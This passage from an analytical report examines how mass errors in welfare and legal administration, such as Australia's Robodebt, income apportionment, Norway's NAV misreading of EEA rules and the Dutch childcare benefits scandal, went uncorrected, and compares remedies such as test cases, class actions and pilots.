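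Very large numbers cause the opposite problem, because even a small change can breach the limits. British claimants won 58 per cent of hearings in the last quarter of 2025, down from 60 per cent a year before. With roughly 14,500 hearings, that drop falls just outside the limits. Universal Credit appeals had risen by 35 per cent, and claimants win these less often, so a change in the mix of cases may explain some of the drop, but not all of it, because success rates also fell within each of the main benefits. By the next quarter the overall rate was back at 60 per cent, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026). An agency with this many appeals would do better to base its limits on how much the rate has varied in the past, and to treat a breach as a reason to look at the files.

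The chart also lags behind the decisions being appealed. British appeals now take around eight months, and an agency sending 20,000 letters a week would send almost 700,000 in that time. Australia's tribunal takes a median of 10 weeks to decide a Centrelink case, which would still be long enough for the agency to send 200,000 letters.

The reasons for reversals can reveal a fault from far fewer cases than the overall reversal rate can. Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Robodebt cases made up only about 1 per cent of the first-tier tribunal's social security work. Even if the tribunal had overturned all of them, its reversal rate would have risen by at most about one percentage point. But a tally of the reasons would have shown that members repeatedly rejected income averaging.

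Nobody kept a tally of appeal results in Robodebt cases. The tribunal's files did not label these cases, so finding them for the Royal Commission meant searching debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. A similar search of internal reviews was not feasible, so the number of people who lost at that stage and gave up is unknown.

Managers and outside observers can also watch for an agency that stops defending its decisions. The reason may be innocent, since defending a decision about a small debt can cost more than the debt is worth, and new evidence may persuade officials that the claimant is right. It is much more worrying when an agency drops the cases people challenge but keeps using the same method against everyone else.

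### Robodebt's unpublished rulings

People who appealed decisions by Australia's Department of Human Services appeared before the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where hearings were private, only the applicant attended, and rulings were not published.

In March 2017 one of these cases came to Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. He put questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, recounts that the department did not attend and sent written submissions that left two of the questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. A month before the Ombudsman's report was published, Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt.

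Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. Other members had similar doubts, and between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging, compared with about 114 that accepted it. Carney's article counts only around 210 rulings against Robodebt, probably because it leaves out decisions that just found the evidence in one case too weak.

The department's lawyers saw no grounds for challenging the March 2017 ruling. If they were right, the department had good reason to stop averaging. Instead it accepted the result for that applicant and kept averaging, arguing that not every tribunal member rejected the method. This was a poor defence because, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the 114 favourable decisions had not considered the relevant law.

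An appeal to the second tier would have settled the question sooner, but it would also have been public. In May 2018 someone advising the department recommended against challenging a ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department never appealed. It also didn't tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, so other applicants could not rely on it.

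Even inside the department, the rulings did not circulate widely. The Royal Commission found that the department's secretary, its most senior official, was not told about them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling that Robodebts were legally unenforceable.

Carney estimates that only one in 2,000 of the 794,000 Robodebts reached the tribunal. Applicants first had to go through two rounds of internal review, and the department sometimes refused or delayed the formal decision they needed to appeal.

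The rulings came too late to prevent the first wave of averaged debts, but the department went on averaging for 32 months after Carney's first decision, until a Federal Court case led it to stop. Carney lost his tribunal post in September 2017, although the Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 he criticised the scheme in a journal article. The article and another tribunal ruling prompted the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm for advice. The firm's draft advice, delivered in August 2018, concluded that averaging was not permitted, and the department left it as a draft.

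### What Australia has changed

Four of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal with this failure. Recommendation 20.1 called for Services Australia, the renamed Department of Human Services, to identify important first-tier cases and bring them to senior officials' attention. Recommendation 20.2 called for training to help its lawyers take proper account of tribunal rulings. Recommendation 20.3 called for the Department of Social Services to have a system for reporting significant decisions to its secretary, and 20.4 called for the tribunal to publish first-tier decisions that mattered for law or policy.

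The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed the last two as implemented and the first two as still under way that November. The Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, a ministerial statement issued a year after the government's 2023 response, counted 20.1 and 20.2 as done. Services Australia had sent 11 of its completed recommendations to an independent body for final checks, so the two documents may have used different standards for completion. By 2026, Carney considered the recommended repairs to the review and oversight system largely complete.

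The biggest change is the new Administrative Review Tribunal, which took over in October 2024. It must publish any decision that its president thinks involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025, and by the end of July it had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier social security decisions. Publishing a small share is reasonable if most cases depend on one person's circumstances, but readers now rely on the tribunal to pick the right ones. Second-tier social security hearings are no longer public.

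The president must also notify ministers and agencies of systemic issues, and the agency concerned then has three months to respond. The current president, Justice Emilios Kyrou, believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

According to *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (Kyrou, 2026), he had issued only two notices by July 2026. The first arose when the Department of Social Services appealed a tribunal ruling on how to allocate income to fortnights and declined to follow it in the meantime. The Administrative Review Council, a revived oversight body, decided not to hold an inquiry but published guidance in June 2026 on how agencies should implement rulings. The High Court eventually agreed with the department about the law. Tribunals can be wrong, so an agency that disagrees with a ruling should get a higher body to decide the point,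 which Robodebt's managers avoided doing.

The second notice concerns tax refunds that the government automatically takes to cover family benefit debts, without considering whether the person can afford it. A member of the tribunal's registry staff spotted the pattern in its cases. The council agreed in November 2025 to investigate and was still investigating in July 2026.

Carney thinks the reforms do more to help individuals than to catch mass errors, because so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal. The unlawful cancellation of job seekers' payments, which began in April 2022, supports his view. Neither the old tribunal nor the new one warned of the problem. The department responsible eventually noticed that its automated system did not match the law.

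## Why does legal correction take years, and when is it quick?

The legal question that ended Robodebt was whether averaged tax data could prove a debt by itself, and it took about a month to answer. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, recounts that the Department of Human Services asked the Solicitor-General in August 2019 and learned in September that it could not. Government lawyers had raised the same doubt almost five years earlier, so the difficulty of the law does not explain the delay.

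| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions begin | September 2016 | October 2013 |
| First court challenge | February 2019 | April 2015 |
| Agency stops the practice | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| Agency reverses old decisions in bulk | From mid-2020 | By August 2017 |
| First compensation settlement | November 2020 (A$112 million) | October 2022 (US$20 million) |
| Claimants receive that compensation | 2022 | 2024 |
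| Second compensation settlement | Approved June 2026 (A$475 million) | None |

Michigan's agency stopped the practice within about four months of being sued, and Australia's within nine, although the lawsuit may not have been why Michigan stopped. The longest delays came before the first Australian case and, in both places, after the practice ended but before people were compensated.

### How the question stayed out of court

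Robodebt's officials repeatedly had access to legal advice and did not follow it up. SBS reported that Cameron Brown, a former director at the Department of Social Services, called the 2014 advice "black and white". One of that department's lawyers later found no evidence that the department had shared the advice with the Department of Human Services before the scheme began. But Human Services knew the conclusion anyway. The Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times notes that Human Services' February 2015 brief to ministers mentioned that the scheme would need a change in the law.

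In January 2017, during the public outcry, the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, recommended a legal review of the whole process. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme, decided against it. Golightly had written that she did not want to "scare the horses". Musolino took this to mean alarming the minister, whom Golightly had already assured that the scheme was valid. Musolino said she would have pushed harder if she had believed there was a real problem, but the review was the obvious way to find out whether there was one.

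Neilson reports that the Department of Social Services paid the law firm's invoice for the draft advice of August 2018 without having the advice finalised, and that the department's secretary did not hear of it until November 2019. The department also did not promptly share the advice with the Department of Human Services, which was still raising the debts.

That October a new version of Robodebt began. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, it carried out 247,459 reviews, compared with 681,292 under the version that began in early 2017 and 220,439 before that. Four-fifths of the reviews therefore took place under versions that began after the first public outcry, though not every review produced a debt based on averaged income.

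The Royal Commission recommended that both departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not. This safeguard takes little effort, and by November 2018 it would have forced someone to sign a written reason for shelving that year's draft.

People with robo-debts could not easily challenge them in court themselves. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020) report in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that only 1.1 per cent of debts received a formal internal review, and that Centrelink often refused a review to people without payslips or bank statements.

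Suing was also far too expensive for the sums involved. A court-appointed referee later assessed the reasonable legal costs of the Robodebt class action and its reopening at about A$15.5 million, more than 4,000 times the debt in the first test case. A single claimant's case would have cost much less, but could easily have cost more than the debt. Both test cases depended on Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service where Browne and Brumby-Rendell worked.

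### Two test cases

Madeleine Masterton had worked part-time while studying. In June 2018 Centrelink billed her for A$3,725.04, plus a 10 per cent penalty, and she sued in February 2019. Within a week Centrelink cut the debt to A$602.87. It then recalculated without averaging and found she owed nothing. The government argued that without a debt there was nothing left for the court to decide.

By then the government had good reason to avoid a ruling. Its lawyers advised in March that Masterton had a "very good" chance of winning, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). Dropping her debt cost the government less than A$4,000, while losing the case would have endangered more than A$1.7 billion in debts. An agency can use this tactic against one claimant after another, giving each a fair result while keeping the rule in place. Craig Storen, a former general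 manager at the department, told the Royal Commission he had thought the advice concerned only Masterton, but he eventually accepted that it implied the wider scheme was unlawful.

The government's lawyers suggested consulting the Solicitor-General. Meanwhile, Legal Aid filed a second case in June 2019 for Deanna Amato, who had learned of her debt only when Centrelink took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink had sent eight letters to an old address. After she sued, Centrelink obtained her payslips from her employers and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. A later freedom of information request showed that it had underpaid her by just over A$480.

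Amato's case continued even though her debt had disappeared. One likely reason is that Centrelink had held her money, so she could still claim interest on it. The government conceded on 25 November 2019, about a week before the hearing was due, and agreed to pay her A$92 in interest (Victoria Legal Aid, *Explainer*, 2019). Two days later the Federal Court made the agreed orders. No judge in either case decided the question after hearing arguments from both sides.

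### From one person's win to everyone's refund

The orders settled only Amato's debt. Legal Aid was confident they showed that every debt based solely on averaging was unlawful, but it had to advise other people to ring Centrelink and ask for their money back. In April 2020 its lawyers were still waiting for the government to announce what it would do about the other debts.

The government could not end the class action by cancelling one person's debt, because the case was brought for hundreds of thousands of people. The claimants filed it on the day the government announced it would stop averaging. They argued that the government had been unjustly enriched, meaning that it had kept money it had no right to. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on this claim, and the government then announced refunds. Government News reported that the refunds would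 cover 470,000 debts and 373,000 people. The number of people was 381,000 in later counts.

In Michigan, the state's defences took up most of the time. Grant Bauserman sued for damages in September 2015, after the agency had wrongly taken his tax refund. State law gave people six months to sue or give notice that they would. The agency argued that Bauserman's six months had started with its fraud notice in December 2014, and an appeals court agreed that he was too late.

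In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the period had started only when the agency took his money in June 2015. Another plaintiff, Karl Williams, had lost money earlier and missed the deadline. Under the agency's interpretation, people such as Teddy Broe, whose notices went to an online account he no longer used, could have lost the right to sue before they knew they had been accused.

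The parties then spent three more years disputing whether people could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. The court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that they could, and a US$20 million settlement followed that October. Claimants received the money in 2024, about nine years after Bauserman sued. A separate federal lawsuit had led the agency to correct its procedures by 2017, years before claimants were paid.

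### What officials knew

The 2020 Robodebt settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action applied in September 2024 to appeal against the settlement, and the parties agreed on a new one a year later. Beach (2026) approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It covered a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

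Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, "it certainly became clear by 2017". He thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the years after that than for the scheme's start. But he was deciding whether a settlement was fair, and relied mainly on the Royal Commission's report. No court has tried the claim, and The New Daily (2025) warned that the settlement might mean some questions about who was responsible are never answered.

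The National Anti-Corruption Commission reached narrower conclusions in March 2026. It found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated: Mark Withnell, over the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, over the Ombudsman's investigation. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Musolino and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal trial.

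These conclusions are compatible. The government as a whole had ample warning by 2017, but it is much harder to show what any one official believed. For instance, the Commission accepted that two of the scheme's designers honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Also, an official who suspects a scheme is unlawful but carries on without checking may be recklessly indifferent without having deceived anyone.

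The Commission concluded that if anyone had first obtained competent independent legal advice, the government would very probably have approved the scheme only with a change in the law, or not at all. Getting a written legal opinion to attach to the 2015 proposal would have been far easier than proving, a decade later, what each official had known.

### Foreign students' records in 2025

American courts forced a much faster correction in April 2025. In March, the Department of Homeland Security had compared about 1.3 million foreign students' records with a national database of people's contacts with the police. AIP reports that this produced about 16,000 matches, which officials cut to about 6,400 by removing false ones. They then terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the system that tracks foreign students' compliance with their visas. By 10 April the government had told Congress of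 more than 4,700 terminations, according to Campus Safety's *Trump Administration Restores Thousands of International Student Visas* (2025).

A match could come from a driving citation, a dismissed charge or an arrest that never led to a charge. A team of 10 to 20 people ran the names, and KION reported that the only thing they checked individually was whether the student was the person in the police database. As in Robodebt, officials treated a match as conclusive.

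The case that became the lead challenge began on 7 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. Eighteen days later, government lawyers announced that the students' records would be restored. By then, students had filed nearly a hundred lawsuits, according to WHCP. *ICE is reversing termination of legal status for international students around US* (Har and Brumback, 2025) reported that judges had issued temporary orders in dozens of them. KERO reported that the restoration also covered students who had not sued.

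The correction was quick partly because universities could see the terminations in SEVIS even when nobody had notified them, so the harm soon came to light. Students who stood to lose their studies and their right to stay in the country also had much more reason to hire a lawyer than someone with an A$3,000 debt.

The students could also get urgent orders. A court usually acts before a full hearing only if waiting would do harm that money cannot repair, such as detention or deportation. In *S.Y. v. Noem* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse), the judge granted a temporary order the day after the students requested it. A false debt can ruin someone's finances, but courts generally assume that a later refund will repair the harm.

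Finally, the government could restore a record by changing its status, without recalculating years of payments or giving up budgeted savings. Similarly, HMRC mainly had to restart payments to correct its 2025 child benefit checks, which took two to four weeks.

The number of lawsuits probably mattered too. Most early orders protected only the students who had sued, but the government was losing in many courts at once and could not end the dispute by restoring one student's record. "They got tired of losing," said Charles Kuck, an immigration lawyer quoted in Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025). That is an opponent's explanation. The government said it was restoring the records while it wrote a formal policy.

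Even this correction was incomplete, because some students had already left the country and the government had promised only a temporary restoration. On 22 May a judge barred immigration officials nationwide from arresting students or revoking their status over these terminations while the case continued, according to Axios' *Trump administration can't yank foreign students' visas, judge says* (2025). That August an appeals court kept the order nationwide but allowed arrests based on new information, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chen v. Noem* records. The students got protection within weeks, but the litigation was still going on in November without a final ruling.

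### Remedies for a whole scheme

Class actions make small claims practical by sharing the cost, but the cost is still large. Under the second Robodebt settlement, the government will pay up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs on top of the A$475 million in compensation. The company that financed the reopened case had spent about A$5.9 million by May 2026 and asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation. Beach allowed it A$35 million. He accepted that probably nobody else would have funded the case, and without funding the claimants might have got nothing more.

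About A$440 million remains, or roughly A$3,500 for each of the 125,000 registered claimants reported in SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. Payments will vary widely. People can take a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to start only in mid-2028, more than a decade after some of the debts.

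Only about 34 per cent of the people eligible to register for this settlement did so, and the rest will get nothing from it. The first settlement had not required registration. Beach noted that many in the group plausibly struggle with any kind of bureaucracy, so some of those who missed Centrelink's letters may also have missed out on the compensation.

Suspending a scheme while someone checks it would prevent harm rather than compensate for it later. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia normally stop collecting a debt while the person is disputing it. This helps people who object, but someone who owes the money can also object to gain time. Suspending the entire scheme also protects people who never complain. If the department had stopped sending letters for a month in January 2017 while it consulted the Solicitor-General, it would have delayed about 87,000 letters and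 could still have collected any genuine debts afterwards.

Pausing a scheme can also do harm. If the DWP stopped checking Carer's Allowance, carers who had gone over the earnings limit would build up larger debts. One opponent could also block a lawful scheme if any complaint were enough to halt it. The case for suspension is strongest when the doubt concerns a rule that affects everyone and the agency is collecting old debts, as it was in Robodebt.

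Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) proposed changing the legal process. American law traditionally gives people a hearing when an agency decides their case, and lets the public comment when the agency makes a general rule. Citron argued that automated systems escape both protections, because programmers can change a rule while translating it into code and the person affected cannot see how the computer reached its decision. In Colorado, programmers encoded more than 900 rules incorrectly in the state's benefits system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

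Citron wanted systems to record which rules they applied in each case, officials to explain why they relied on a computer's decision, and agencies to test their software and publish its code. When courts decide whether a procedure is worth its cost, they usually weigh that cost against the benefit to people in individual cases. Citron pointed out that an expert's examination of faulty software could help everyone the system affects. An examination costing A$200,000 would be absurd for Masterton's debt alone, but spread over the 433,000 people with Robodebts, it would cost less than 50 cents each.

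These safeguards would cost money on every system, including those that work well, and publishing code helps little unless someone qualified reads it. Robodebt's main fault was simple enough to explain in a newspaper article. If the department had been required to publish the averaging rule and invite comments before the launch, welfare groups could have raised their objections before the first 20,000 letters went out, rather than in December 2016.

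## Can a mass error happen without automation?

Robodebt applied its averaging rule by computer, but officials can also apply a wrong rule to thousands of cases by hand. Norwegian officials did so for years, and courts sentenced people to prison as a result.

Norwegian law required people to stay in the country while they received certain benefits, including sickness benefit and an allowance for people whose health limits their ability to work. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), so EU social security rules override its own. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *How Norway got EU benefit regulations wrong for seven years*, the welfare agency, NAV, thought those rules protected only people who lived in another EEA country, not those staying there temporarily. Someone on sickness benefit who spent a few weeks in Spain could therefore lose the money or face a fraud charge.

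The people who should have caught NAV's mistake made it too. The National Insurance Court, which hears complaints about NAV's decisions, did not question NAV's interpretation until June 2017. By the time the scandal broke on 28 October 2019, courts had wrongly convicted at least 48 people of fraud and sentenced 36 of them to prison (Verfassungsblog, *The Impossibility of Upholding the Rule of Law When You Don't Know*, 2019), and the count later rose. Norway's Supreme Court ruled on the sentence in one such case in 2017, then acquitted the defendant in 2021 after the case was reopened and a European court gave its opinion (Supreme Court of Norway, *The "Nav case"*).

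A second official's check of a file doesn't help when everyone has learned the same wrong rule. PRIO's *A Social Security Scandal with Deep Roots* reports that many of NAV's caseworkers, who were spread across the country, did not know the EEA rules well. Some employees said they had questioned NAV's interpretation, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *NAV admits blame in welfare scandal*. The title of the official inquiry's report, Norges offentlige utredninger's *Blindsonen* (2020), means "the blind spot" in Norwegian.

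Norwegian officials had wrongly refused, cut or reclaimed benefits in thousands of cases since 1994, when the EEA Agreement came into force, although NAV's head dated the mistake from 2012, when a new European regulation took effect in Norway. The mistake became public only 28 months after the June 2017 ruling. Robodebt's managers continued their scheme for about as long after their first adverse tribunal ruling, so an agency can continue a mistake after losing an appeal even without automation.

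### Australia's payslip problem

The closest comparison with Robodebt comes from Centrelink itself. Before December 2020, its staff often worked from payslips that straddled two Centrelink fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked. They spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered, a method called income apportionment, although the law generally required them to count earnings within a single fortnight.

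Iain Anderson's *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023), the first of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's two investigations of apportionment, gives the example of a casual worker with a payslip for A$1,400. The worker earned A$1,120 of it in one Centrelink fortnight and A$280 in the next. Apportionment assigned A$700 to each fortnight.

Under the simplified test used earlier for Robodebt, the first A$100 earned each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The mistake may then make no difference, because the correct reductions are A$510 and A$90, and apportionment gives A$300 twice, so both total A$600. But if this worker's full benefit is only A$400 a fortnight, the first reduction can't exceed A$400. The correct total is then A$490, and apportionment creates a false debt of A$110. Other work patterns favour the recipient. If the worker had earned the whole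 A$1,400 in the first fortnight and received a benefit of at least A$650, the correct reduction would be A$650, and apportionment would undercharge them by A$50.

Apportionment moved wages by only a few days or weeks, whereas Robodebt averaged them over a whole year. Wages often moved between two fortnights of the same claim, which cancelled out much of the error.

Services Australia re-examined a sample of 970 real debts, and the results fit this (Department of Social Services, *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, 2025). Apportionment had affected about 63 per cent of them. When staff recalculated those debts, about two-thirds fell and one-third rose, with a median change of less than A$100. In over 90 per cent of cases, the person would still have owed something. The sample included only debts from after 2003, and staff did not ask employers or banks for more information.

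The number of people involved was far larger than in Robodebt. Staff may have calculated 5.5 million debts this way, for about 3 million people. The full value of those debts is A$4.4 billion, not the size of the error. If the sample is representative, apportionment affected about 3.5 million of the debts. Even if the average change was A$100, the errors would total about A$350 million, compared with more than A$1.7 billion in illegitimate Robodebts.

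The practice went back to at least the early 1990s, and a 2003 change in the law made it clearly unlawful for most payments. The agencies learned of the problem on 29 October 2020, when Senator Rex Patrick questioned them at a hearing. The practice ended less than six weeks later because Parliament had already changed, for unrelated reasons, how Centrelink would count income.

Anderson accepted that officials had misunderstood the law, whereas Robodebt's managers had known that their scheme needed new legislation. But he criticised how slowly the officials responded. They got conflicting legal advice, paused most affected reviews in 2021, and did not tell his office why until February 2023, although it had been asking about individual delays for almost two years. In *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023), he found that the paused reviews had been waiting an average of 427 days, against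 a target of 49. He also reported that two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were still serving custodial sentences in November 2023.

Nobody knew how far the problem extended, either. Anderson (2025) noted in a submission to the Senate that the agencies first estimated about 100,000 affected debts and raised the figure to 5.5 million only after better sampling.

### Making the old rule lawful

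Officials could not tell which debts were wrong without opening each file. Recalculating them all would have taken thousands of staff many years, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025). Anderson had suggested that cancelling debts in bulk might be fairer than reviewing them one by one. The government objected that people had already repaid A$4 billion, mostly for overpayments that were at least partly real. It also argued that a waiver would be unfair to others who had to repay their debts.

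Parliament instead made the old method lawful retrospectively from 5 December 2025. Services Australia (2026) explains that debts from before December 2020 will not be recalculated and may still have to be repaid. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee noted that the law does not cover Robodebt's averaging of tax data. People can apply until 29 January 2027 for compensation of up to A$600 for each affected debt.

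For most people this is a reasonable deal, since A$600 is well above the typical error. It does much less for anyone with a criminal record. Prosecutors had to prove every material fact beyond reasonable doubt, and Anderson warned that some people may have been convicted of taking money they never received. He found nothing in the bill that directly dealt with their convictions.

In June 2026, the High Court of Australia's unanimous decision in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) settled how staff should have done the calculation. Matthew Chaplin, a casual grocery worker, had a debt of A$806.16, and his weekly payslips did not record which days he had worked. The court held that if nobody could establish when someone had earned the money, the decision-maker had to count it in the fortnight when the person received it. Staff therefore had a lawful method all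 along that required only the date of payment.

### British pensions and train fares

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions underpaid pensioners mainly because its staff forgot or postponed a task. Many people who reached pension age before 2016, most of them women, could get a larger pension when they turned 80 or when their spouse retired or died. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) found that caseworkers had to set a reminder by hand for some of these dates, and sometimes didn't. When a reminder came up, staff could leave it waiting because managers prioritised new claims. Staff also had to consult at least three computer systems and apply rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood.

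The missed reminders had a common cause and nearly always cost the pensioner money, although each one looks like a random slip. The earliest underpayment that the DWP had found by 2021 dated from 1985. Its routine checks missed the problem because they covered recent changes to a claim, such as a new address, rather than whether the whole pension was right. The DWP also measured error by sampling, but the underpayments in any one year were too small to stand out. Individual pensioners, a former pensions minister and a financial journalist exposed the mistakes in 2020.

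By March 2025 the DWP had identified 130,948 underpayments worth £804.7 million, according to its *State Pension underpayments* (2025). Automatic reminders might have prevented many of them, and the National Audit Office recommended that the DWP consider automating more of the work.

The DWP has since had to correct another pension error that began with paperwork. Many child benefit claim forms submitted before 2000 lacked the National Insurance number that links a person to their pension record. Pensions Age's *DWP identifies over 12,000 state pension HRP underpayments* reports that in about 15 months the DWP found 12,379 resulting underpayments, worth around £104 million.

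Train companies in England and Wales made a much more obvious legal mistake. Since 2015, the single justice procedure has let a magistrate decide some minor criminal cases from the papers alone. It covers some railway offences, but not those under two subsections of an 1889 Act, such as failing to produce a ticket. Four companies used it for those offences anyway. Northern alone brought 28,631 such prosecutions between August 2020 and May 2024, according to Rail Express' *Over 28,000 fare evasion prosecutions dropped*.

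A magistrate or clerk could have spotted the problem by comparing the subsection on the charge with a list of permitted offences. They let tens of thousands of cases through, which suggests that bulk processing can weaken human review even when the law requires a person to make each decision.

The Department for Transport eventually alerted the Ministry of Justice. In August 2024 the chief magistrate declared six test cases void in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie* (Westminster Magistrates' Court, 2024). Irish Legal News' *England* put the number of convictions involved at more than 74,000, but the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, later said just over 59,000 had been quashed. The regulator stressed that the companies' error was procedural and did not mean the passengers were innocent.

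### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, harsh rules and a risk model both contributed to the harm. The tax authority paid working parents a benefit towards nursery and childminder fees, and the parents had to pay the rest. If a parent could not prove they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit rather than a proportion of it. A parent who had received €10,000 and fallen €500 short on their share could owe the full €10,000.

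The law did not clearly require this all-or-nothing interpretation. Officials chose it, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years before reversing its position in October 2019. Officials also treated every parent who used a suspect childcare agency as a likely fraudster, and refused repayment plans to people they labelled grossly negligent.

From 2013 the authority also used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the model exposed foreign nationals to more checks. But officials made the decisions, and they interpreted the law in a way that left families owing thousands of euros over a missing receipt. Without the model, officials would still have ruined families, though a different and perhaps smaller group.

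In 2017, the Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and journalists and members of parliament then uncovered the rest. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### What automation added

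None of these agencies published what share of its work was automated, so the table's second column is only a rough guide.

| Case | Who or what applied the rule | Scale | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian benefits abroad | Caseworkers and judges | Thousands of cases | 7 years from the 2012 regulation, 25 from the EEA Agreement |
| Australian apportionment | Staff | Up to 3 million people | At least 17 years |
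| UK state pensions | Staff, with reminders set by hand | 130,948 underpayments | About 35 years |
| Rail prosecutions | Train companies and magistrates | Just over 59,000 convictions | About 4 years at Northern |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Staff, with a risk model from 2013 | More than 40,000 parents | About 12 years |
| Robodebt | Computer | About 433,000 people | About 3 months from full rollout |

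A wrong rule that all staff follow is enough to cause a mass error, even without automation. Staff can even make as many errors as a computer. Apportionment affected about 120,000 debts a year over the roughly 28 years for which Services Australia has records, if the sample's rate of 63 per cent holds throughout. Robodebt's refunds covered 470,000 debts from a little over four years, or about 110,000 a year.

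A human bottleneck protects people only from errors in the work it restricts. Centrelink's old limit on reviews of tax records did nothing to contain apportionment, because staff used the method in their ordinary work whenever someone's earnings needed correcting.

Robodebt did more harm per debt because its rule was worse. Automation increased the number of debts by making years of old discrepancies cheap enough to pursue.

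Automation also made the harm happen faster. Northern took almost four years to bring its 28,631 invalid prosecutions, while Robodebt at full speed sent that many letters in ten days. The slower errors lasted longer, as the complaint model predicts. Pensioners especially had little reason to complain, because nobody had sent them a demand.

The comparison of durations is not entirely fair, however, because a system launched in 2016 has not had 35 years to go wrong unnoticed. All of these cases are also known because they became scandals, so they can't show whether automated agencies make mass errors more often than others. Staff may still be applying wrong rules that nobody has noticed, and some agencies will have fixed faulty software before it did much damage.

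How quickly a known error can be corrected depends heavily on what the agency recorded. The chief magistrate voided Northern's prosecutions in a two-minute hearing because the charge and the procedure were enough to identify every invalid case. The DWP had to scan its computer systems for pensioners at risk and then review 857,050 cases, using both automation and experienced staff, according to DWP's *Baroness Sherlock letter*. Centrelink's debt records did not show where staff had used apportionment, so the agency could not separate the wrong debts from the right ones without opening 5.5 million files.

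## What can a pilot show before a scheme is scaled up?

A pilot is a small trial of a scheme, run to find its faults while they affect few people. HMRC ran one in 2024 before it expanded its use of travel records to check child benefit claims. The results looked good, but during the rollout the following year HMRC stopped payments to about 14,400 eligible families.

Child benefit goes to around 6.9 million British families. In 2026–27 it is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. A family that moves abroad usually loses the right to it, but HMRC may not hear from a parent between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday. HMRC relied on parents to report a move and could keep paying for years if they didn't, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

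### The 2024 pilot

HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and found 4,262 people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of these for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and removed another 527, or 12 per cent, who appeared to still be working in the UK.

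That left 3,656 enquiries. In each, HMRC immediately stopped the payments and asked the claimant to prove that they lived in the UK. It concluded that 2,245 of the claimants, or 61 per cent, were ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other child benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments.

HMRC also stopped paying people who never replied, so the 61 per cent may include some who were eligible but missed the letter or gave up. Failure to reply is still better evidence here than it was in Robodebt, because a parent living in Britain will usually notice when a regular payment stops.

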